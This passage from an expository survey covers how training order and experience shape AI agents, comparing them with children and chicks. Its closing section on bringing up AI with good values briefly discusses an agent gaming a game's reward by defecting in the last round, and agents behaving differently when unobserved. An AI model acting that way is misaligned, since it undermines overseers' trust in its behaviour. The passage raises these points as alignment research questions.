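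The researcher could also train both robots on the same further recording, with equal time in each room, and then let them choose again. The robots might come to represent cups alike while their room preferences still differed. When agents share a final phase of training, researchers therefore need to test both what the agents represent and what they do when free to act.

### Word learning in a simulated room

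In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017) trained an agent to follow one-word instructions in a simulated room. The agent saw two objects and a word such as "pencil" or "blue". It earned 10 points for bumping into the right object and lost 10 for bumping into the wrong one. A successful attempt typically took about 60 small movements. The full vocabulary had 56 words for shapes, colours, patterns, shades and directions.

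The agent learned its first words slowly and then sped up. Part of the delay came from having to learn how to see and move. To test whether knowing words also helped, the researchers trained one agent on two words and another on 20, then taught new words to both. Both agents could already find their way to an object, but the one that knew 20 words learned the new ones faster.

This experiment varied the content of the earlier training rather than its order. The agent with 20 words had seen a wider range of objects and had probably trained for longer. Training a third agent on two words for as many episodes as the 20-word agent received could separate these advantages.

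The researchers also tested the effect of order, using 40 shape words. One agent trained on all 40 from the start. The other began with two and moved on to five, ten and then 40, each time after averaging at least 9.8 points over 1,000 attempts. The agent that began with two words learned the full set sooner. The published curves measure only performance, and they average the best five of 16 runs with different settings, so they show what a well-tuned agent can do rather than what a typical one does.

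A third experiment varied the mix of words. The researchers taught agents a made-up word, "dax", that always referred to a black pencil, then asked them to choose a dax from a blue pencil and a black fork. Agents that had learned eight colour words and no shape words chose by colour, as expected, but so did agents that had learned eight of each. Agents that had learned 20 shape words and no colour words clearly preferred shape. The mix of training words therefore determined which feature the agents relied on, but the experiment did not vary the order of the words.

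Hill and colleagues examined the agent's internal representations of words. These clustered by type, such as shapes and colours, and shape words drew more on the later layers of the agent's visual network than colour words did. But the study compared kinds of word, not agents with different histories, so we can't tell from it whether the agent that started with two words ended up organised differently.

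### Curious robots

Changing an agent's rewards is another way to change its experience. Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) did this in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, which *Science Advances* published in July 2026. Their simulated robot had two wheels, a jointed arm, a low-resolution camera and 16 touch sensors. It received commands such as "push left red cone". Six verbs, six colours and five shapes gave 180 possible commands. Each robot trained on 60 of them, and the researchers tested it on the other 120.

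The reward for an action had three parts:

reward = task reward + η × information gained + α × randomness of movement

η and α are the weights on the last two parts. The information gained, which is the curiosity term, measures how far a new observation moves the robot's internal estimate of its situation. If the estimate is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and an observation moves its centre by 2, the gain is 2²/2, or 2. A move of 0.2 gives only 0.02. As the robot gets better at predicting what an action will do, that action yields less information, so other actions become more attractive.

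The researchers trained ten robots with curiosity about all their senses and ten without curiosity. After 60,000 training episodes, the curious robots succeeded on 85.1 percent of the new commands and the others on 41 percent. But the robots without curiosity were still improving, and after 120,000 episodes they reached 80.8 percent. Tinker and colleagues conclude that curiosity mainly makes learning faster and isn't strictly necessary. This result fits the view that agents that learn in different ways end up performing about equally well.

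The experiment varied the robots' motivation, which also changed the data they collected. A simulated tutor named any goal a robot achieved, even one that was not in the command. A robot that knocked things about could therefore hear more descriptions of its own actions. Since the second object in each scene was random, the tutor may also have named combinations that the robot was never commanded to act on. The most curious robots also earned a reward when the tutor's speech was unpredictable, which gave them another reason to seek these descriptions. *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language*, an account from OIST, the researchers' institute in Okinawa, describes robots that were still knocking over objects halfway through training, although no task required it.

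It would help to run a yoked control, in which a robot without curiosity learns from a curious robot's recorded episodes. If the robot without curiosity reached 85 percent after 60,000 episodes, the curious robot's advantage would come from the experience it collected.

Vocabulary size had an even larger effect than curiosity. Robots with only four verbs, four colours and three shapes succeeded on 29 percent of their new commands. Every robot trained on a third of its possible commands, so these robots trained on 16 commands instead of 60. This part of the study varied the content of training, changing both the number of examples and the variety of words.

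### Representations that formed and then shifted

Tinker and colleagues also examined how the curious robots represented commands by plotting the main directions of variation in the robots' internal activity for each command. After 60,000 episodes, the verbs lay in a similar arrangement for every colour, so the robots represented the action and the colour largely separately. After 30,000 episodes, this pattern was still incomplete, especially for "touch the top", "push left" and "push right".

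The published plots show this structure only for curious robots, so it is unclear whether robots without curiosity had formed the same structure by 120,000 episodes, when their success rate was about as high. Comparing the two groups would help show whether different histories lead to the same representation. The public dataset *Robotic agents for "Curiosity-driven development of language"* includes network weights for many of the robots, which should make the comparison easier.

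In another experiment, the researchers swapped the meanings of two commands. When the command was "watch magenta pillar", the robot earned its reward for going near the green pole, and when the command was to go near the green pole, it earned its reward for watching the magenta pillar. In nine of ten robots, success on these two commands rose, fell and then rose again to a higher level. In ten robots trained without the swap, success on the same commands rose steadily.

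The researchers plotted one robot's internal activity at three points. At 15,000 episodes, the commands had no clear arrangement. At 30,000, the robot had formed a general rule and grouped each swapped command with others that used the same verb, which led to the wrong action. By 60,000, it had reorganised its representation around the exceptions, so that each swapped command lay near the commands that called for the same action.

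Later training therefore changed an early structure in this robot, which counts against the strongest form of the lasting-mark view. However, final success on the swapped commands ranged from 5 to 90 percent across the ten robots and averaged 51 percent, so some robots never learned the exceptions well in the time they had. The swapped commands were also in the training from the start, and the stages appeared without any change in the training, so the curve can't show whether meeting the exceptions earlier or later would make a difference.

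### Choosing what to practise

A curious agent can also choose between whole tasks. One common rule rewards progress, measured as the drop in error since the last attempts. Suppose a robot's error stays at 5 percent on an easy task and at 100 percent on an impossible one, but falls from 60 to 50 percent on a third. Only the third earns a reward, so the robot practises it until progress slows. proto.life's *curious robots will teach us about ourselves* (2017) describes robots that used such a reward to move past actions that were too simple and leave aside those too hard.

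Poli and colleagues tested how 275 infants aged 8 to 15 months explored, then built similar curiosity into artificial networks, according to their abstract, reprinted in MindBlog's *Curiosity shapes brain-like architectures and functions* (2026). The networks chose which of 20 cognitive tasks to train on, under limits modelled on the physics of real brains. The researchers conclude that curiosity and these physical limits together were enough to produce complex neural architectures and cognitive abilities.

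Two ingredients are enough, but that doesn't show that the order of the tasks made a difference. This would be easier to test here than with a robot, because researchers could give other networks the tasks that the first network chose, either in the same order or shuffled.

What an agent practises can also depend on what it has already learned to represent. In *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration* (2018), an agent first watched changes in its surroundings without acting, and learned a representation of them. It then used that representation to set its own goals. With suitable learning methods, it explored about as wide a range of outcomes as an agent whose goals came from a representation designed by engineers. The experiment compared ways of representing goals and measured the variety of outcomes, so it provides little evidence about order. But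 it illustrates how earlier learning can limit later practice, because a feature missing from the representation learned in the first stage could never become a goal in the second.

### Reward schedules designed by hand

Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba's work on reward schedules, introduced in the first section, compares orders of motivation more directly. Besides evolving schedules, Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba tested some designed by hand. One followed the proposed human order, from agency to novelty to reactivity, another reversed it, and a third kept the three weights equal throughout. The table gives average scores over ten seeds.

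| Rewards during training | Door task | Corridor task |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Equal weights throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Human order | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed order | 0 | 0.63 |
| Best evolved schedule | 0.74 | 0.90 |

The human order failed completely on both tasks. Equal weights, which had no order, also failed, so the extra rewards themselves may be the cause. Only the corridor task suggests that direction matters. The average of 0.63 and the wide spread between seeds there are about what seven successes and three complete failures would give, while the human order failed all ten times.

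The difference could be due to which reward came last. The human order ends with the reward for being close to the goal. An agent can collect that reward by waiting beside the goal, whereas reaching the goal ends the episode and stops the reward. The reversed schedule ends with a reward for any action that changes the agent's state, which doesn't favour waiting. Ending both schedules with the same phase, using only the task reward, would show whether the agents could recover.

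The evolved schedules don't isolate the effect of order either, because the search could change the size of the extra rewards as well as their timing. On the corridor task, the two searches that produced reliable schedules gave the extra rewards low weights, which brought their agents closer to training on the task reward alone. On the door task, the largest gain from four searches is only about 1.5 standard errors. A better test would keep the total size of each reward the same in every group and change only its timing. The study measured only performance, so agents with similar scores could still have learned to represent their surroundings differently.

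### Growing senses

An experimenter can expand what an agent perceives in stages without changing its rewards. In 2025, Arditi, Nagai and colleagues did this with a reinforcement-learning agent. According to Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba's summary, the agent's performance improved in two ways. It learned faster and ended with a better policy, which is the rule it uses to choose its actions. Elman similarly expanded a network's memory, but that network's predictions did not affect which sentences it received.

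An agent with a narrow view also behaves differently, so widening its view in stages changes the data it later collects. To separate this effect from that of seeing less at first, a researcher could record the agent's movements and give a second learner the full view along the same path. If the second learner did equally well, the narrow view would have helped by changing where the agent went. If it did worse, seeing less at first would have helped in itself. Another agent could receive the same view widths in shuffled order, to test whether the view needs to widen steadily.

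### Growing bodies

A robot's body also affects its experience, because the same motor command can move a short-legged robot forward but tip a long-legged one over. The four-legged robots described in the first section walked further if their legs grew at the right speed. Naya-Varela and colleagues suggest that short legs kept the robots stable, so the search had more workable ways of walking to build on.

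The timing of the improvement fits this explanation. When growth ended, the growing robots were not much better than the fixed-body robots, and most of their advantage appeared afterwards. The best robot whose growth ended at generation 60 later walked 2.14 metres in a three-second test, compared with 1.78 metres for the best fixed-body robot. The early stages may therefore have given the search a better starting point for later improvement, as the lasting-mark view would predict.

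The researchers also let the joints start with half their range of motion and gradually gave them the rest, but none of the six speeds they tried produced a significant improvement. Growing the legs did not make the robots more robust to changes either. When the researchers altered leg length or joint range by up to 10 percent, robots with and without staged development lost similar shares of their performance. Naya-Varela and colleagues describe an earlier study by Bongard in which changing bodies did make robots more robust.

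We can learn little about representations from these experiments. The controller's only input was a regular wave that set the rhythm of its steps, so the robot sensed nothing about the world that it could represent. The legs also grew over generations of an evolutionary search, not during one robot's life. The study varied the order of the bodies and measured how far the robot walked.

Researchers are still pursuing the idea with other bodies. The 2025 *Conference Program* of the IEEE International Conference on Development and Learning lists work on two-legged robots that grow and on a simulated infant whose body and senses both develop. Agents with senses would allow a more informative comparison, because researchers could give the same sensory recordings to agents with different bodily histories and measure how similarly the agents represent them.

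### Learning too much from the first experiences

Agents can also overfit to their earliest experience, a problem that Nikishin and colleagues named the primacy bias in 2022. It can arise even when an agent samples evenly from everything it remembers. Suppose an agent stores every episode and, after each new one, trains on 32 episodes drawn at random from its memory. By the 1,000th episode, it will have trained an average of about 240 times on the first episode but only about 22 times on the 500th.

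This resembles warm-starting, in which an image network trains first on a small part of its data. The damage can be greater for an agent, because a policy that fits the first few episodes too closely may keep collecting similar ones. The agent then has a poor set of memories as well as a badly trained network.

One remedy is to reset part of the network now and then while keeping the stored episodes. This also tests whether the problem is in the weights or the episodes. If the reset network learns well from the same episodes, they were good enough and the weights were the problem. If it does no better, the early bias may have made the episodes less useful too. A learning-rate reset repaired much of the damage in Pawlak's image networks, but those networks trained on fixed data. An agent, which gathers its own data, could need both a reset and new exploration.

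Primacy bias overlaps with loss of plasticity, the decline in a network's ability to learn. Long training of any kind can cause loss of plasticity, whereas primacy bias concerns the effect of early experience in particular. A researcher could tell them apart by giving two agents early training of equal length, one on varied episodes and the other on a few episodes repeated many times.

The size of the memory also matters. Tinker and colleagues' robots went through 60,000 episodes but kept only the latest 256 in memory at any time, so any lasting influence of the first episodes had to survive in the weights or in the robot's habits. An agent that never discards anything keeps training on its earliest experiences, which could preserve their influence or, once the memory is large and varied, dilute it.

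### Chicks and agents in the same world

The closest match between an animal's developmental history and a machine's comes from controlled rearing, in which researchers raise newborn chicks in a restricted visual world and give artificial agents the same one. This removes a major obstacle to comparing animals with networks, because the two usually learn from very different material. If chicks and agents still develop differently, researchers can look for the cause in how they learn or in what they start with.

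Chicks suit this research because they imprint, which means that early experience gives them a lasting preference for their parents and siblings. In *Imprinting in autonomous artificial agents using deep reinforcement learning*, Lee, Wood and Wood used reinforcement learning and curiosity to study which learning mechanisms could produce imprinting. Pairing curiosity with imprinting is interesting because curiosity usually draws an agent towards what it can't yet predict, while an imprinted chick stays close to what it knows.

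Controlled rearing gives chicks and agents worlds with the same content, but this alone doesn't test whether order matters. To test order, researchers could raise one group of chicks and agents with object A and then object B, and another group with B and then A. Both groups would then spend an equal period with both objects before the test. A preference for whichever object came first would be an effect of order, and the researchers could compare its strength in chicks and agents.

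Even in identical surroundings, a chick and an agent would not have identical experience, because each decides where to look. If the chick keeps turning towards one object, its view of the room soon differs from that of an agent that wanders. Researchers could reduce the difference by reconstructing what the chick saw and training a yoked network on it. They would also need to measure more than preferences, because a chick and an agent could approach the same object while recognising it by different features.

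## How far the comparison with childhood holds

Researchers can raise a chick and an artificial agent in the same room, but they can't do that with a child and a network, so any comparison of a child with a network has to allow for many differences at once. Even so, engineers take training ideas from childhood, and psychologists use networks to test theories about children.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik's essay *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (The Humanist Review, 2026) uses three stories to explain what AI still can't do. One is about a golem, a clay creature that comes to life and gets out of control. The Templeton Foundation reports her view that this story doesn't fit current systems. Another is the folk tale of stone soup, in which travellers offer to make soup from a stone and the villagers supply the real ingredients. A language model resembles the soup because people wrote the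 text it learned from. The last story is about a digital child, the picture behind most work on developmental histories.

### What the comparison has going for it

Thinking about childhood has led to experiments that engineers had little other reason to run. Measurements of infant eyesight, for example, led Lu and colleagues to try changing contrast in stages during training, which made a network rely much more on shape. Elman's claim about starting small is doubtful, but it led Rohde and Plaut to work out when a simple beginning helps a network learn grammar.

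Children also learn language from far less data than models do. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates how many words people hear and read, and compares the totals with the training data of two language models of the time. The essay *The sample efficiency black hole* gives a more recent figure for the largest models.

| Learner | Words or tokens |
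|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million |
| 20-year-old who also reads a lot | 400 million |
| GPT-3 | 500 billion |
| Chinchilla | 1 trillion |
| Recent frontier models | tens to hundreds of trillions |

Ten trillion tokens is about 170,000 times the higher estimate for a five-year-old. Raviv and colleagues transcribed between 6 and 27 million words per child from the First 1,000 Days project's recordings, which fits the estimates for children. Frank has also said that toddlers start to produce sentences after about 10 to 30 million words, whereas GPT-2, an early language model, would produce nonsense after training on 30 million (Wilkins, 2026, *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*).

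The gap shows that much more efficient learning is possible, but not what makes children efficient. Frank suggests three possible causes: structure that evolution built into the brain, experience through several senses, and conversation with other people. Part of the gap may also come from giving children easier tests. Frank doesn't list the order of experience, although adults simplify their speech to young children, which could act as a curriculum.

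Copying the order of a childhood doesn't mean using as little language as a child hears, either. The CurLL text, which followed childhood up to the age of ten, contained about 200 times as much language as a ten-year-old would have heard by Frank's higher estimate.

### Training on an infant's view

Researchers can also train a network on the kind of data that children get. Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, trained models to connect pictures with words using 863 hours of head-camera video from 31 children aged 6 to 30 months. They trained the same models on three other collections of roughly similar size. They used two designs, a contrastive one that learned to match pictures with text and a generative one that learned to write captions. The test covered nouns, adjectives and grammar, using words from each model's own training data, and guessing would score 50 percent.

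| Training material | Match between pictures and words (0 to 1) | Contrastive model | Generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infants' head cameras | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Adults' head cameras | 0.017 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Photographs with captions | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

Existing models that had trained on far more data scored between 78.8 and 93.4 percent.

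To measure the match, the researchers had an existing model rate how well each utterance fitted the picture at that moment, then rate the same utterances paired with random pictures. The score is 0 if the two sets of ratings have the same distribution. The infants' video scored close to 0, presumably because a parent may be talking about lunch while the baby looks at a sock. The rating model had learned from pictures and text on the web, so it might miss some matches in an infant's tilted view. With a second rating model, the infants' video scored 0.059, which is still very low.

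The researchers then mismatched some of the photographs and captions. The contrastive model still scored 61.2 percent with three quarters of the captions shuffled, and fell to chance only when all of them were. So this kind of model can learn despite a lot of irrelevant speech, but apparently not as much as an infant hears.

The infants' data were much more useful for learning language alone. A text model trained on the transcripts scored 72.4 percent on tests of grammar and meaning, where chance is again 50. Training it on the pictures as well lowered the score slightly, to 71.4.

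Lin and colleagues have turned the problem into a public challenge in which entrants must train their models only on the infants' video. The models should learn to connect words with pictures without getting worse at handling either alone. The researchers would take success as evidence that the main obstacle is the learning method rather than the amount of data.

They also describe the 863 hours of data as comparable in scale to a young child's experience, but a child who is awake for 12 hours a day gets that much in 72 days. By the age of two, a child has had many times more, all of it in one household with the same people and objects. The poor scores may therefore be partly due to too little data, or to data from too many homes.

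The comparison also didn't test the effect of order, because it varied the source of the material. The collection would suit a test of order, since it covers two years of development. But it starts at six months, and in Sheybani and colleagues' experiment the most useful video came from infants aged two to four months.

### What each learner starts with

Evolution has shaped a baby's brain before the baby experiences anything, while a network usually starts from random weights. Some psychologists think infants are born with basic knowledge of objects, people and events, while others think the brain's wiring only makes such knowledge form quickly. In MIT's *What children can teach us about building better AI*, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum says that AI can start out very dumb and become very smart, whereas people are intelligent about simple things from the start and build on that.

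Engineers choose a network's layers, objective and learning rule, so a network with random weights doesn't start completely blank. Even the First 1,000 Days agents, which began with no knowledge of language, had separate parts designed for sorting sounds and predicting them.

Pretraining makes the comparison harder. It could be the machine's counterpart of evolution, since it happens once, uses a huge amount of data, and produces a model that can learn a new task from a few examples. If so, we should compare a child with a pretrained model, and the gap in how much data each needs becomes much smaller. But pretraining also resembles a lifetime of learning, because it teaches a model facts that no child is born knowing, such as the capital of France.

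Pretraining gives an AI agent a starting point for later learning, as evolution does for a child, but that starting point can contain far more specific knowledge. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it carries 2 bits, and the whole genome comes to about 750 megabytes. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, far too many for the genes to specify one by one, so they encode rules for growing a brain instead. Pretraining sets every weight directly, and even a small model with 1.7 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 3.4 gigabytes.

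If pretraining plays the part of evolution, the model's childhood begins after pretraining, and the order of the pretraining text isn't part of it. Researchers could test pretrained networks and networks with random weights on the same child-sized curriculum, both in order and shuffled. If order mattered only for the pretrained networks, the effect of a human sequence might depend on the network having a suitable start. The EgoBabyVLM challenge excludes this test because its rules forbid entrants to begin with weights trained on other data. That keeps out web knowledge, but also anything that might stand in for evolution.

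### What sets the pace

The timing of a child's stages depends partly on the child's own development. Eyesight improves as the eyes and brain mature, and a baby gets a new view of the room when it learns to crawl, which some babies do months before others. Experimenters, however, usually change an AI system's input after a set amount of training. In Lu and colleagues' visual diet, the images cleared a little after every epoch, however much the network had learned.

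For simplicity, Raviv and colleagues used the same schedule of waking hours for all eight agents. The children varied a lot, with the age at which they knew half the words on the checklist ranging from 12 to 22 months.

Some artificial schedules depend on the learner's progress. Hill and colleagues gave their agent more words only after it had done well with the ones it had. To test whether waiting for the learner helps, a researcher could record when in training one agent receives new words, then use the same timing for agents with different random seeds. If those agents learned as well as the first, any benefit would come from the schedule's pace rather than its fit with the individual learner.

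Sight, movement, sleep and the brain's plasticity all change in a child's first year, so it is hard to tell from watching children which change matters. With a neural network, researchers can introduce one of these changes in stages and hold the rest fixed. This makes networks useful to psychologists, though a finding about visual contrast, for example, applies to children only if their brains use contrast in a similar way.

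### Choosing and getting an answer

Children help shape the experiences they learn from. In Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language*, Caroline Rowland, who studies how children acquire language, says that children use all their senses and keep creating new chances to learn by exploring, while AI systems learn passively, mainly from written text.

A network trained on video from a child's head camera is like a yoked learner paired with that child. Suppose a toddler points at a spoon because she wants to know the word, and her father answers "spoon". The network receives the same word and picture, but it might have learned "spoon" weeks earlier and still have trouble with "cup". The father responded to what the child needed at that moment, but the recording can't adjust to what the network has yet to learn.

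Lin and colleagues write that future models will need to use cues such as pointing and gaze, the effects of actions, and people's tendency to talk about what has just happened or is about to happen. A better model could learn to use some of these from video, but it still couldn't ask a question. To see how much that matters, researchers could let a simulated tutor answer one agent's questions and give a second agent the full recording. If the second agent learned just as well, good recordings of childhood would be enough.

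### One curve, two mechanisms

An agent whose vocabulary grows at the same rate as a child's may not learn in the same way as the child. Raviv and colleagues fitted their agents' settings to each child, but even a perfect match without that fitting would not establish a shared mechanism.

The curve they fitted to each child is S-shaped. The share of the checklist that a child knows at age t is:

share known = 1 / (1 + e^(−S × (t − T)))

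T is the age at which the child knows half the words, and S sets how steeply the curve rises. With T at 16 months and S at 0.5, the child knows 12 percent of the words at 12 months and 88 percent at 20 months.

At least two kinds of learner produce exactly this curve. In the first, known words help with learning new ones, so the vocabulary grows at a rate of S × share known × share unknown. In the second, each word is learned independently after enough repetitions, so common words are learned sooner than rare ones. If the learning dates are spread around 16 months in the right way, the total follows the same curve.

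An intervention would show whether knowing some words helps a child learn others. Suppose a caregiver teaches a 12-month-old extra words, chosen at random, until the child knows 50 percent of the list. If knowing those words helps, the child is now four months ahead and will know 88 percent at 16 months. If it doesn't, the child will learn the remaining words at the usual ages and know about 72 percent at 16 months. Researchers could easily run this test on an agent and, on a smaller scale, on children. Comparing which words the child and the agent learn first would be more informative than comparing how many they know.

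We can still learn something about children from an agent even if it learns by a different mechanism. Nativist theories hold that children learn language so quickly because they are born with some knowledge of it. The agents started without any and learned nearly all the English speech sounds the researchers tested. Inborn knowledge of speech sounds therefore doesn't seem necessary for learning them, at least when the speech is clean, though children might have it anyway.

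Failures are harder to interpret. The low scores of models trained on infants' video don't show that children need inborn knowledge to connect words with objects, because the models also lacked touch, movement, conversation and most of a child's hours of experience.

### Bringing up an AI to have good values

Some people hope the comparison extends to values, and that developers could bring up an AI to be good. *Intro to Ontogenetic Curriculum*, a post by a member of a team in the AI Safety Camp research programme, makes a case for studying this. Human values form gradually during upbringing, and people develop new ones in new surroundings. If researchers understood which conditions reliably lead people to good values, they might be able to create similar conditions for an artificial agent.

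The post also argues that training in a set order gives developers control over when an agent learns something, so they could step in at the right moment for a particular value. It also raises the possibility that engineers rely too heavily on the learning algorithm. A child depends on supervision at first and later learns independently, so a different division of work between algorithm and curriculum might produce agents that are easier to understand and correct. Similar proposals would start a model on simple cases of right and wrong and leave complicated moral choices for later, as parents tend to do.

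The post offers these as research questions, and the evidence behind them comes from people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had argued in 2008 that this kind of evidence doesn't carry over to AI. His essay *Detached Lever Fallacy* is named after a science fiction story in which a captain finds a lever that makes an alien ship pass through asteroids, pries it off and expects it to work on his own ship. Yudkowsky thinks kind parents are like that lever, because they affect a child through inherited machinery that responds to kindness. We overlook the machinery because every child has it, whereas parents differ.

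He supports this with a point from biology. An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always has thick fur, because it must also sense the cold and respond to it. The cold triggers the growth, but most of the mechanism is genetic. Likewise, a child who becomes kind when treated kindly needs more inherited structure than one who would be kind regardless.

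Children's inherited response to what they experience isn't always to copy it. Children who grow up hearing a mixture of makeshift languages develop a full grammar that the speech around them lacked. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI built to maximise the number of paperclips would still do so after a loving childhood. He argues that if developers knew how to make an AI that becomes kind in response to kindness, they would find it easier to make one that is simply kind.

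Research on infants gives some support to the idea of inherited machinery. *AI Is the Ultra-Processed Food of Childhood*, by Dana Suskind, a surgeon who gives deaf children cochlear implants, describes a "social gate" in the infant brain that evolved to let other people shape the child's development through eye contact and quick responses. She says robots can now produce these cues, and infants of six to eight months respond to them physically. If a robot can trigger the response, the machinery must be in the infant. Her account is a popular summary of her own book, so it is only modest evidence.

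### Replies to the lever argument

One reply is that the lever might contain the mechanism after all. A forum comment, *Using examples of people being stupid*, points out that we know nothing about how aliens would build their ships. For language models, this is more plausible than it sounds, because human writing contains many examples of people responding to kindness and cruelty, and a model that learns to predict that writing has to represent those responses to some extent.

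A more important reply is that training can build responses that nobody inherited or programmed. Yudkowsky wrote that programmers would have to craft an AI's resentment line by line, but that isn't true of a trained network. Nobody wrote code specifying which requests Sam and colleagues' models should refuse. The models learned this from examples, and the timing of those examples may have made some difference.

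Training could also teach an agent to respond to kindness itself. Suppose an agent plays ten rounds of a game with a partner who helps first and then copies the agent's previous move. In each round, each player gets 3 points if both help and 1 point if neither does. If only one helps, the helper gets nothing and the other gets 5. An agent that always helps earns 30 points, and one that never helps earns 14. Reinforcement learning would therefore push the agent towards returning help.

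But the highest score in this game is 32, and the agent gets it by helping for nine rounds and cheating in the last. So training builds a conditional response, though not quite the one the developers wanted. This supports another part of Yudkowsky's argument, that arranging for the right response is the main problem. Learning from human writing has a similar weakness. The model learns about resentment along with gratitude, and it can predict how a kind person would behave without being kind.

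The paperclip example assumes that experience changes an AI's beliefs but never its aims. That would be true of a program with a fixed goal. But training a neural network adjusts all its weights, including any that determine its aims, so upbringing could in principle change those aims. The disagreement is therefore about whether a particular kind of training changes an agent's aims or only teaches it which behaviour earns a good score.

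### Evidence that would bear on it

An experiment could separate the effect of being treated kindly from the effect of being rewarded for kindness. One group of agents would train with patient, generous partners but earn rewards only for completing tasks. A second would have neutral partners and earn extra rewards for considerate actions. A third would have neutral partners and earn only task rewards. All three groups would then go through the same long final phase, and the researchers would test them in unfamiliar situations where being considerate lowers their score and nothing suggests that anyone is watching.

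If Yudkowsky's argument is right, the first group would act no better than the third. If it acted better, the researchers could repeat the experiment with agents that had never trained on human writing. The writing would seem to have supplied the machinery if the benefit then disappeared. If the second group were also considerate in the new situations, training would have built a response that goes beyond the rewarded cases. The agents would have learned only what earned points if their good behaviour stopped when it was no longer rewarded.

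None of these groups tests the claim about timing. To test it, the second group would need the design suggested earlier for safety lessons, with equal amounts given at different points in training.

### Where the metaphor helps and where it misleads

Some uses of the childhood metaphor are harmless because the experiment would be the same without them. Researchers can call an epoch two months of life, for example, or compare replay to sleep.

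The metaphor is useful when it suggests a specific, testable change to training, such as beginning with low contrast or slow video. Researchers can compare each change with a shuffled control, and if it helps, engineers can use it whether or not it works the same way in children.

The comparison with childhood misleads when people use it in place of evidence about the machine. The term "critical period" suggests a window that closes for good, yet resetting the learning rate repaired much of the damage in Pawlak's networks. "Raising" an AI suggests that good treatment will affect it as it usually affects a child, but the agent may have nothing that responds to such treatment.

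Giving a model a mental age is misleading too. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* describes a test of basic visual skills, such as following a line through a tangle. Researchers gave it to 80 children and to the leading models of early 2026. Most of the models scored below the average three-year-old. The best model beat the three-year-olds but was about 20 percentage points behind the six-year-olds, while models of this kind scored above 90 percent on a test of expert knowledge. Newer models may do better on the visual tasks, but these models reached expert level in one area before they could match a six-year-old in another, which isn't a stage any child goes through.
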